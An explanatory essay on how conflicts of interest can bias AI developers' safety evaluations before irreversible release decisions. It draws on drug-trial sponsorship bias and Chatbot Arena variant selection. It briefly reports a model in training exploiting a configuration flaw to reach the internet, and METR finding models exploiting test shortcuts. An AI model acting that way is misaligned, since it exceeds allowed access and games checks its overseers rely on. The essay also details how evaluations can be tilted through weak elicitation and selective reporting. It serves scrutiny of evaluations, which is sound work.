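# Can research paid for by an interested party inform a decision that cannot be undone?

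## What counts as interested research on a pending decision?

Research is interested when the people who conduct it or pay for it stand to gain or lose from the decision it informs. A drug company runs trials of a drug it hopes to sell. A physics laboratory studies whether its own collider is safe to switch on. A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) tests its newest model for dangerous abilities and then chooses whether to release it. In each case, the decision is still open when the study begins. The conflict of interest doesn't make the study worthless, but it makes it hard to know how much the study should count, especially if the decision can't be undone.

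An interested party is a person or organisation that stands to gain or lose from a pending decision. The sponsor pays for or commissions a study. The evaluator carries out or reviews the tests, and may work inside or outside the developer. A third-party evaluator belongs to a separate organisation, regardless of who pays for the work.

### Three roles, often in one company

In any decision of this kind, someone produces the evidence, someone decides, and someone benefits. Medicine separates at least one of these roles. The drug company runs the trial and collects the profit, but a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses that comparison to argue that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, any more than drug companies can approve their own drugs. The comparison supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because regulators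 rely on drug companies' own tests and the law only bars the companies from making the final decision.

An AI developer usually keeps the final say as well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. Staff test a model and report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can make them without the group. A committee of the board can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. This is a real check, though the board is also part of OpenAI.

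That text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The roles seem largely unchanged. In OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the same advisory group may review the company's safety determinations and the same board committee oversees them.

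OpenAI is typical in this respect. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) find that the leading developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what is made public and how it is interpreted. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest too, since they write from the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and similar bodies, which might well get more work if governments took their advice. American law has so far changed this only slightly. A California law passed in September 2026 lets organisations earn a state designation as independent verifiers but doesn't require developers to use one. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028.

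### How far the sponsor stands from the study

A developer that runs a study in-house decides which dangers to test for, how thoroughly to test, when to stop and what to publish.

A developer also has a hand in research, though less directly, when it pays an outside organisation to do the work. The developer chooses the organisation, agrees the scope with it and decides whether to hire it again. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that an evaluator who depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable assessments. Many assessors are also small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes, so they are more exposed to this dependence. These arguments are about incentives, and whether paid evaluators actually favour the developers who pay them is a separate,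 empirical question.

The job the developer gave the outsider also matters. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes several such jobs. An outsider can check the developer's own tests, investigate the question afresh with its own methods, or supply expertise and labor that the developer lacks. In the last case, it is closer to temporary staff than to a check. A reader who sees an outside firm's name in a safety report should want to know which of these it did.

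Other evaluators take no fee but still need something from the developer, such as early access to the model or free credits for running it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat this dependence as itself a loss of independence. They define an evaluation as independent if evaluators can choose methods, interpret results and report them without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, because no provider can withdraw it at will, but they count a provider's free credits as only partly the evaluator's own. They also discuss Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose access, even if nobody censors them.

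Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that teams who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never got beyond partial independence. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from their measure of independence, which already includes whether an evaluator can carry on without a provider's approval. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because an unpaid evaluator who fears losing access is in much the same position as a paid one who fears losing the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that even embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, can lose their independence if the developer controls too much of their access, notes or records.

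Publicly funded researchers don't depend on a developer's fee or fear losing it as a client. Thurnherr and colleagues list independence and access to classified information among the advantages of having government institutes develop the tests, and high cost among the drawbacks. But before release, the developer generally decides who can see the model and in what form, and companies also hold much of the relevant expertise and data. Developers therefore keep some influence even over publicly funded research.

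### What a developer's own evaluation consists of

The evaluation starts with tests of whether the model can do the dangerous thing at all. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages, from the first idea to release of the agent, and whether it can use tools such as those for ordering materials online. Automated tests run on every model the framework covers. If the advisory group wants more evidence, it can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or having experts try to misuse the model.

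A test score means little without elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to draw out the most a model can do. A model will look weaker than it is if it refuses the questions or lacks the right supporting software. OpenAI says it therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, using the best supporting software available, and regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

The effect can be large. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which performance rose by up to 59% when the budget increased from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at the largest budget tried. Tests can also overstate ability. METR, an outside evaluator that measures AI ability by how long a task takes a skilled human, first estimated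 roughly 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The developer next compares the results with a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it has said it will act differently. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High", at which a model must have adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical", at which it also needs them during development. A model is High for biology if, for example, it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI wrote these thresholds itself, and it decides whether a model has crossed one by weighing the scores along with everything else it knows. If the model has crossed one, a second round of tests checks whether the safeguards work.

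Before anyone makes the decision, the developer reports its research in documents such as system cards and risk reports. A system card is a technical report on what the model can do, how the developer tested it, what risks turned up, what safeguards the developer added and what limitations it knows of. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) describes one, along with tests by an outside security firm, Irregular. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues how dangerous its systems are and why its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes, for instance to protect intellectual property.

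Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026, after running its own tests, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused any work with Astra that did not meet its tightened security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and that it needed stronger safeguards. An interested evaluator can evidently reach a conclusion that delays its work and costs it money. But this is limited evidence of impartiality, because a company that sells capable models may not mind announcing that it has built an extraordinarily capable one.

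### Which decisions can be undone

An irreversible commitment is a decision whose main effects cannot be undone once it is carried out. AI developers make decisions that range from easily reversible to irreversible.

Most releases go through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model while the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can restrict or withdraw such a release within hours, but it can't undo what people have already done with the model. OpenAI watches most closely for dangers whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", and for those, even a reversible release could do permanent damage before anyone could withdraw it.

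A developer that publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models, cannot recall them. Weights are the numbers tuned during training, and anyone who has them can copy, run and modify the model. People can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which is why OpenAI says its tests should include such retraining if it plans to release the weights. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest testing some closed models as if they were open too, because weights can leak.

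Independent researchers can test a published model as thoroughly as they like without anyone's permission, but only after the decision that their results might have changed.

Training can be only partly undone. A developer can stop a run. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training on models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It stopped again after 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration flaw to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* puts that halt at 11 days and adds that OpenAI can now cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. But stopping a run doesn't undo anything the model did outside it, and even if the developer deletes the files, its staff still know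 what they learned about building such a model.

Waiting is the easiest choice to reverse. OpenAI has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and could release it next month if satisfied with the evidence. Delay harms the developer and people who would have used the model, but most of that harm stops growing once the delay ends.

### Why anyone relies on it, and how it goes wrong

Decision-makers use interested research mostly because the developer has the model, the data, the expertise and the money. Before release, the alternative to the developer's evidence is often no evidence. Fairness is another argument. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced models, so arguably they should carry most of the cost of testing them. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly wanted developers to produce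 at least the baseline account of the risks, and outsiders to be able to validate, challenge or extend it with their own information. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment can complement internal work but cannot replace it. The Forum represents the industry, but it's hard to dispute the narrow point that internal teams know their own systems best.

Bias is a more important concern than fraud when a developer does the research. Fraud, which means reporting what one knows to be false, does happen, but results can be biased, or systematically tilted, without anyone lying. Suppose a team with a launch date runs the hacking test at 10 million tokens and accurately reports a score just under the threshold. A team that hoped to find danger would have tried 100 million. The Frontier Model Forum's list of faults for reviewers to look for in safety arguments includes two that honest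 people often commit: treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and dismissing findings that don't fit.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes the self-evaluations that AI companies have published as often sophisticated and commendably transparent, but limited because the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity.

Trusting a procedure means asking whether these tests would have revealed the danger if the model had been dangerous, and whether the developer could have kept the result to itself. The people at the developer may well be trustworthy, but asking whether they are doesn't help much, because someone can think highly of them and still dislike the answers to those two questions.

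Three safeguards could improve those answers, though how much each one helps is an open question. Independence means that someone other than the party that gains does the testing, pays for it or chooses the evaluator. Timing means fixing the questions, measures and thresholds before anyone knows the results, which researchers call pre-registration. Disclosure means telling readers who had a stake in the study, how the evaluators did it and what the developer removed from the report before publication.

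## Do sponsored studies favour the sponsor, and how?

Sponsored studies do favour the sponsor, on average. The best evidence comes from medicine, where thousands of trials declare who paid for them. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, published a review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in 2017. It pooled 75 papers, each of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that somebody else funded. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

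Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report efficacy results that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio for the studies' overall conclusions was slightly higher, at 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51).

An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), reports an odds ratio of 4.05. This looks much larger than Cochrane's figure, partly because the two are in different units. If half of the independent studies favour a product, the odds are one to one, and multiplying those odds by 4.05 gives about 80 favourable sponsored studies in 100. That is a gap of 30 studies, about twice the 14 that Cochrane's figure implies.

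Cochrane's searches stopped in 2015. More recent data also suggest that sponsored studies favour the sponsor, but they are harder to interpret. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The comparison has no unsponsored group, and the most cited trials probably succeed more often than other trials.

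Lisa Bero, the senior author of the Cochrane review, called it "definitive evidence" of bias in an announcement from the University of Sydney, but the review rated its evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. For results about harms it had only four papers, and the ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. An interval that wide is consistent with a large bias, no bias or a bias in the other direction, though Cochrane calls the harms results "similar". This gap matters because someone making an irreversible decision will usually care more about the harms than about how well the product works.

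*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs and found the reverse of the usual pattern, with smaller estimated benefits in the sponsored studies. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials will lose a lot of money if it overestimates the drug's benefits in animals. Even so, 18 of the 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

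### The innocent explanations

Companies test drugs they expect to succeed, because a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. They also pay for more of the later trials, which take place after the weakest drugs have dropped out. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes an analysis in which 85% of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, compared with 50% of government-funded ones. The researchers noted that the industry trials tended to be at later stages, which might account for some of the gap.

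Companies also run their trials at least as carefully as others do. Cochrane found no difference in how sponsored and unsponsored studies randomised patients, concealed who would get which treatment or followed patients up. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. Poor blinding tends to make a treatment look more effective, because people who know they got the new drug expect to improve. Better blinding should therefore have made the sponsors' results look worse.

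This is why Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias which standard quality checks cannot explain. Those checks assess whether researchers ran each trial properly. They don't cover why the company chose that particular rival drug, whether other trials went unpublished, or whether the company's drug was simply better. The unexplained gap could therefore reflect a lot of bias or a lot of good judgment about which drugs to test, and a comparison across different drugs can't separate the two. Even if the whole gap were bias, a reader couldn't tell from an average over thousands of trials whether a particular trial was biased.

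Oostrom got around most of this by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different sponsors. Such trials are common. Wyeth, for instance, paid for fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in twelve. In the three trials with other funding, it came out ahead once. A better drug can't explain the difference, because both groups of trials compared the same two molecules.

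Across all the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials she could match in this way, Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved (an increase of 0.17 standard deviations from a base of 0.35). The result held when she controlled for how long the drug had been on the market. She also found that companies test better drugs, which is an innocent explanation for better results, and that they choose weaker drugs to compare them with, which is a less innocent one. The 49% is the difference that remains after holding both fixed.

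Most of that remainder came from selective publication. When Oostrom added the unpublished trials, the sponsorship effect shrank by more than half. The sponsored trials were much like the others in length, dose, size and the age and severity of their patients, and the effect was smaller among trials registered in advance. She can't rule out differences in design that her data didn't record. Selective publication may also be especially easy with psychiatric drugs, because their effects are small relative to the noise, so the same drug will come out ahead in some trials and behind in others, and its maker will have plenty of results to choose from.

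### The trials nobody printed

Outsiders can rarely tell which studies have gone unpublished, but for American drugs they can. A company that wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials, whatever they found, and the agency receives the plans before the trials begin. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used the agency's files to check what had happened to 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

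The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, journals never published 22, published 11 in a form that made them look positive, and published 3 as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did, and for one drug the exaggeration reached 69%.

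Selective publication doesn't require anyone to fabricate data. The 2008 paper leaves open whether sponsors didn't submit the disappointing trials or journals, which favour positive results, rejected them. But Oostrom found that good results improved a trial's chance of publication less when the drug's maker had no involvement, which is hard to explain if journals were doing all the selecting.

Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the study under the same title, using 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials published in agreement with the FDA's verdict rose from 11% to 47% (the 11% is 4 of 37 trials, slightly different from the original count). The exaggeration in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when they counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Still, six of the fifteen negative trials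 went unpublished, and two more were presented as positive.

A company can disguise failed trials using real data. Two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine had each failed. The published article combined them into one analysis, switched to a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and reported a statistically significant result. Turner and colleagues combined the two trials under the original method and found no significant result (p = 0.27), so the change of method had made the difference. The article did report the two separate failures, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

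An AI developer's tests can go unreported in the same way, and there is usually no equivalent of the FDA's file. If a developer runs 40 tests and reports 25 in its system card, the reader normally has no list of the other 15.

### Other ways to tilt a study

A sponsor makes many choices before publication. The University of Sydney's summary of the Cochrane review lists how the question is framed, how the study is designed, conducted and analysed, which results are reported, and the "spin" put on the conclusions. Each has a counterpart in AI testing. But there is no body of matched comparisons like Oostrom's for AI developers, so what follows describes how such a bias would work, not how often it happens.

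A sponsor can get a favourable result by asking a question it already knows the answer to. After regulators had approved Vioxx, Merck ran a trial to show that it caused fewer stomach problems than an older painkiller. Oostrom quotes Merck's own chief scientist, who placed the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". A company can run such a trial impeccably and learn nothing. An AI developer can do the same with an easy benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). To show that its model refuses dangerous requests, it could test the model on a few hundred bluntly worded requests for bomb recipes, which almost any recent model will refuse, and truthfully report a refusal rate of 99%. The test would not show how the model responds to the less blunt requests that someone who really wanted a recipe would make.

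The choice of comparator, which is what the product is tested against, can also favour the sponsor. A drug will look better against a weak rival, or against a good rival at too low a dose. The 2003 review named this, along with publication bias, as a likely explanation for its results. In AI the comparator is called a baseline. In an experiment that measures how much a model helps novices plan a biological attack, the model will seem to help a lot if the control group has only a library. If the control group has last year's chatbots, the new model will seem to add very little, and the developer can say that it creates no meaningful extra risk. Both baselines are defensible because they suit different questions, but the developer chooses which question to answer. A series of models could also each add "very little" to the one before while the total help they give novices keeps growing.

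The choice of sample can also favour the sponsor. A trial can enrol patients who are likely to respond and leave out frail ones. Oostrom looked for this in the data she had on patient characteristics and didn't find it. An AI developer chooses the tasks, the human testers and the version of the model, since it usually has several versions at any time. It can test one version and release another, or test many and report only one.

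Choosing when to stop can also bias a result. A researcher who checks the data at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the result reaches the usual 5% significance level, has about a 14% chance of finding an effect when there is none. AI testers make a similar choice during elicitation, because someone trying to draw out a model's hacking ability can always try another prompt, better tools or a larger budget. If the tester stops when the score looks reassuring but carries on when it looks odd, the final scores will be biased towards reassurance, even though each decision to stop seemed reasonable.

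Medical researchers sometimes interpret results by comparing them with a fixed threshold, and sponsored studies tend to fall on the favourable side of it. Analysts of cost-effectiveness often treat a drug as good value if it costs less than $50,000 for each extra unit of health. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that industry-sponsored estimates fell below that threshold more often than unsponsored ones, and that all the sponsored studies concluded that the drug was good value.

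Developers' thresholds for dangerous capabilities are often much vaguer than $50,000. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help. Suppose novices with the model complete 30% of the steps in a mock laboratory task and novices without it complete 20%. If the developer had to define "meaningful" beforehand, it might have chosen anything above five percentage points. Once it has the result and a release is days away, it can find good reasons why ten points isn't much, without changing the wording of the threshold.

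The last choice is how to word the conclusion. Cochrane found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Among the statin experiments on animals, the sponsored ones also had weaker results but more favourable conclusions. This bias does little harm to people who read the results, but many read only the conclusion. If a model mostly failed a hacking test, its developer could write that it "found no evidence of dangerous capability" or that it "could not rule out dangerous capability with more effort", and both statements might be true.

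### Which way a developer wants to be wrong

A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective, so a reader knows which direction of bias to expect. With AI, the direction depends on the test. On a test of dangerous abilities, weak elicitation makes a model look safer, and the developer can release it with fewer safeguards. On a coding test whose results customers will read, the developer benefits from strong elicitation because it makes the model look more able.

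The effect can be large even when nobody cheats. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of hacking problem on 20% of its attempts. If the tester gives it ten independent attempts and counts the problem as solved when any of them works, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are accurate, and which one to report depends on who would be using the model. An attacker can try ten times and needs only one success, so the 89% is closer to the danger. The 20% is more useful to a customer who can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. A developer that wanted to look good would put the 20% in its safety report and the 89% in its advertising.

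Developers don't necessarily do this, and OpenAI's stated policy of testing for danger with its best supporting software is right. Developers don't always have an incentive to get low scores either. A company that sells security tools may welcome a high hacking score. A high score can also be a mistake, as METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was.

A reader therefore has to ask, for each test, which error would have suited the developer, rather than just discount every reported result by the same amount. It also helps to compare the effort put into different tests of the same model. If the coding score comes from many attempts with elaborate tools, and the score for helping with weapons comes from one attempt without tools, the weapons score probably reflects the test more than the model.

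### The best of 27

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by popularity, not danger. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. It assumes that each AI model has a hidden level of skill, and that the chance of one beating another depends on the difference between their levels. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

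Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million of these contests. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model at once, under code names, and published only the score of the version they released. They identified the hidden models largely by asking each one who had made it. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The paper's conference abstract adds that the developer with 27 variants then released one model publicly, which ranked second.

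Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants and publishes the highest score. Each score will differ slightly from the true level because a limited number of people voted. The standard error, σ, measures the typical size of this error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that all ten scores fall below the true level is only 1 in 1,024, so the published score is almost certainly too high. On average, it is 1.54σ above the true level.

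We need a value for σ to convert this into points. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, and the margins of error were about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best score | In points, if σ is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |
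| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

The two identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. A developer could have gained those four places by entering the same model twice and keeping the better score.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That's correct (two equal models would differ by about 12 points on average), but a developer who enters many variants is exploiting exactly that noise. Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent figures from its simulations, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from twenty. Arena replied that the 100 points came from an arbitrary choice about how much the variants differ. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the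 simulation, identical submissions produced an effect about a tenth as large. Arena puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

Arena's estimate fits the arithmetic well. If the best of 50 is 2.25σ too high and that equals 11 points, σ is about 5, which is reasonable for a model with 3,000 votes. Luck alone probably adds 10 to 25 points, depending on how many votes each variant gets. Any much larger gain must come from real differences between the variants. Arena considers this part of the gain good, because a developer that tests widely will find the model people like best.

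I'd be a point if what people like best were the same as what the leaderboard's readers want to know.

The model a company enters on a leaderboard can differ from the one it releases, as happened with Llama 4. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operator stated that the Maverick model Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. A software developer's blog reproduces the statement (Willison, 2025). The operator said it would add the downloadable version and score it separately.

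Private testing may bring a second advantage, because a developer with more variants on the site sees more of the visitors' requests. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that increasing the proportion of leaderboard data from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that the related test has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so it may not predict how people would vote.

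Both sides of this argument have something at stake. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena depends on the developers it ranks, more so now than when it wrote its reply. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported annualised revenue of $100 million from evaluations that Arena sells to AI developers and other businesses.

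The same selection could do more damage in a safety test. A developer with ten equally dangerous versions of a model could test them all and report the lowest score, which would on average be 1.54σ below the true value. Testing the chosen version again would correct that error, provided it happened before the release. New votes can correct a leaderboard score later, but a developer can't take back published weights if the second score is higher.

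Arena has changed some of its rules since the dispute. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score at launch for a model released early on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public. Arena removes the model if the two differ. It also marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which corrects for most of the luck in those scores. Another version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to publish every score, including those of rejected variants, but Arena still gives the rejected variants' scores only to the developer.

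## What can a decision-maker learn from a party that wants a yes?

When a developer withholds some of its results, readers may suspect that they are bad, because the developer would have had reason to publish good ones. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion is enough to make an interested party reveal everything it knows, including what hurts its case.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller can be as vague as it likes but can't lie. If it labels a box "at least six apples", buyers can work out that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they can conclude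 that a box with no label is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so it may as well print the true number.

The same thing could happen with safety reports. Suppose developers privately grade their models from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (safest), and each grade is equally common. If readers treat a model with no published grade as average, a 3, developers with a 4 or a 5 will publish. Readers then realise that the silent developers have a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so developers with a 3 will publish too. That leaves only the 1s and 2s silent, so developers with a 2 will also publish. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, and readers can infer their grade. Economists call this process unravelling. It doesn't require readers to have any experience of the developer, and Grossman showed that it happens even with a monopolist.

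In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has many separate pieces of data and can hide any of them but can't falsify them. A developer with many test results is in a similar position. The buyer must respond with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the salesman withheld is very unfavourable.

### Where the argument fails

The biggest weakness, as Milgrom himself pointed out, is that the buyer has to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the individual facts. The FDA comes close to this for drugs because it has the trial plans on file, but readers of an AI developer's safety report usually can't do it at all.

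A reader who doesn't know what evidence exists can't tell whether a developer is silent because it found something bad or because it found nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a seller whose research is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good news and stays quiet about bad news, so bad products look the same as those whose research was inconclusive.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are unsafe and that developers' tests give a clear answer 70% of the time. Developers announce that 630 models are safe and say nothing about the other 370, which are the 270 safe models with inconclusive tests and all 100 unsafe ones. A sceptical reader should therefore put the chance that a silent developer's model is unsafe at 27%, up from 10%. A developer that knows its model is unsafe will be happy with 27%, but the estimate is unfair to the developers of the 270 safe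 models.

The argument also holds only if the claims are easy to check. Grossman contrasts a claim about a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate is more like the doctor's.

When a seller can't prove that a car is well built, Grossman suggests a warranty as a substitute. The seller can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers can be suspicious of one who won't. But this only works if the buyer can observe the breakdown and the seller can afford to pay. No developer could fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so warranties are least useful for the irreversible decisions where a reader would most want them.

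Limited attention causes a milder problem. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the results, and found that the salesman will show him the best ones. If there are 200 results and the buyer has time for 10, he sees the top 10 and assumes the other 190 are no better than the worst of those. He isn't fooled, but he learns much less than he could have.

Finally, unravelling depends on readers who are suspicious and can act on their suspicion. If readers kept treating silent developers as average, developers with a 1 or a 2 would stay silent. Grossman's buyers can refuse to buy the apples, but when a developer makes the release decision itself, an outsider may draw the right conclusion from a missing result and have no way to stop the release.

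### An honest inquiry that convicts the innocent

A sponsor that has to publish everything can still choose which study to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how valuable this choice is, using the example of a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order), but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

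With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of every seven innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, this investigation implicates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, or 50%, which is just enough for her to convict (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent). She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. The prosecutor hasn't lied or hidden anything, and she understands why he chose this investigation.

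The judge hasn't made a mistake, but the investigation is worthless to her. If she acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the evidence, she correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, so she is again right in 70.

A more demanding judge limits what the prosecutor can achieve. If she needed to be 75% sure, he could implicate only 10 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, and the conviction rate would fall to 40%. Robertson studies such a judge, who especially dislikes convicting the innocent, and finds that this dislike makes persuasion less effective.

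Kamenica and Gentzkow's results also imply that the prosecutor gains nothing from an investigation if the judge would convict without one. Similarly, a developer has no strategic reason to run a test that might come out badly if everyone expects a release to go ahead unless somebody proves that the model is dangerous. If people expect the model to be held back until the developer has shown that it is safe, the developer has a reason to test, but also a reason to pick a test that is only just convincing enough.

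### One pass, three tries

The same arithmetic applies to a safety test. Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe, and that 80% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones fail the test. If 1,000 systems each take the test once, 20 of the 100 unsafe systems and 855 of the 900 safe ones pass, for a total of 875. The chance that a system is unsafe after one honest pass is therefore 20/875, or about 2.3%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

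odds of unsafe after a pass = odds before × (chance that an unsafe system passes ÷ chance that a safe system passes)

Here that is 1/9 × 0.20/0.95, or about 0.023. The closer the ratio on the right, 0.20/0.95, is to one, the less the reader learns from the pass.

Now suppose the developer runs the test three times and reports a pass if the system passes at least once. An unsafe system fails all three attempts with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, so it gets a reported pass 48.8% of the time. A safe system almost always gets one. The chance that a system with a reported pass is unsafe is then about 5.1%. A reader who thinks there was only one attempt will put the risk at 2.3%, less than half the actual figure.

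If the developer designs a test that everything passes, the ratio is one and the risk stays at 10%. Trying repeatedly has almost the same effect. With ten independent attempts, a reported pass leaves the risk at about 9%.

| What the developer reports | Unsafe systems with this report (of 100) | Safe systems with this report (of 900) | Chance of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass on its only try | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
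| At least one pass in three tries | 48.8 | 899.9 | 5.1% |
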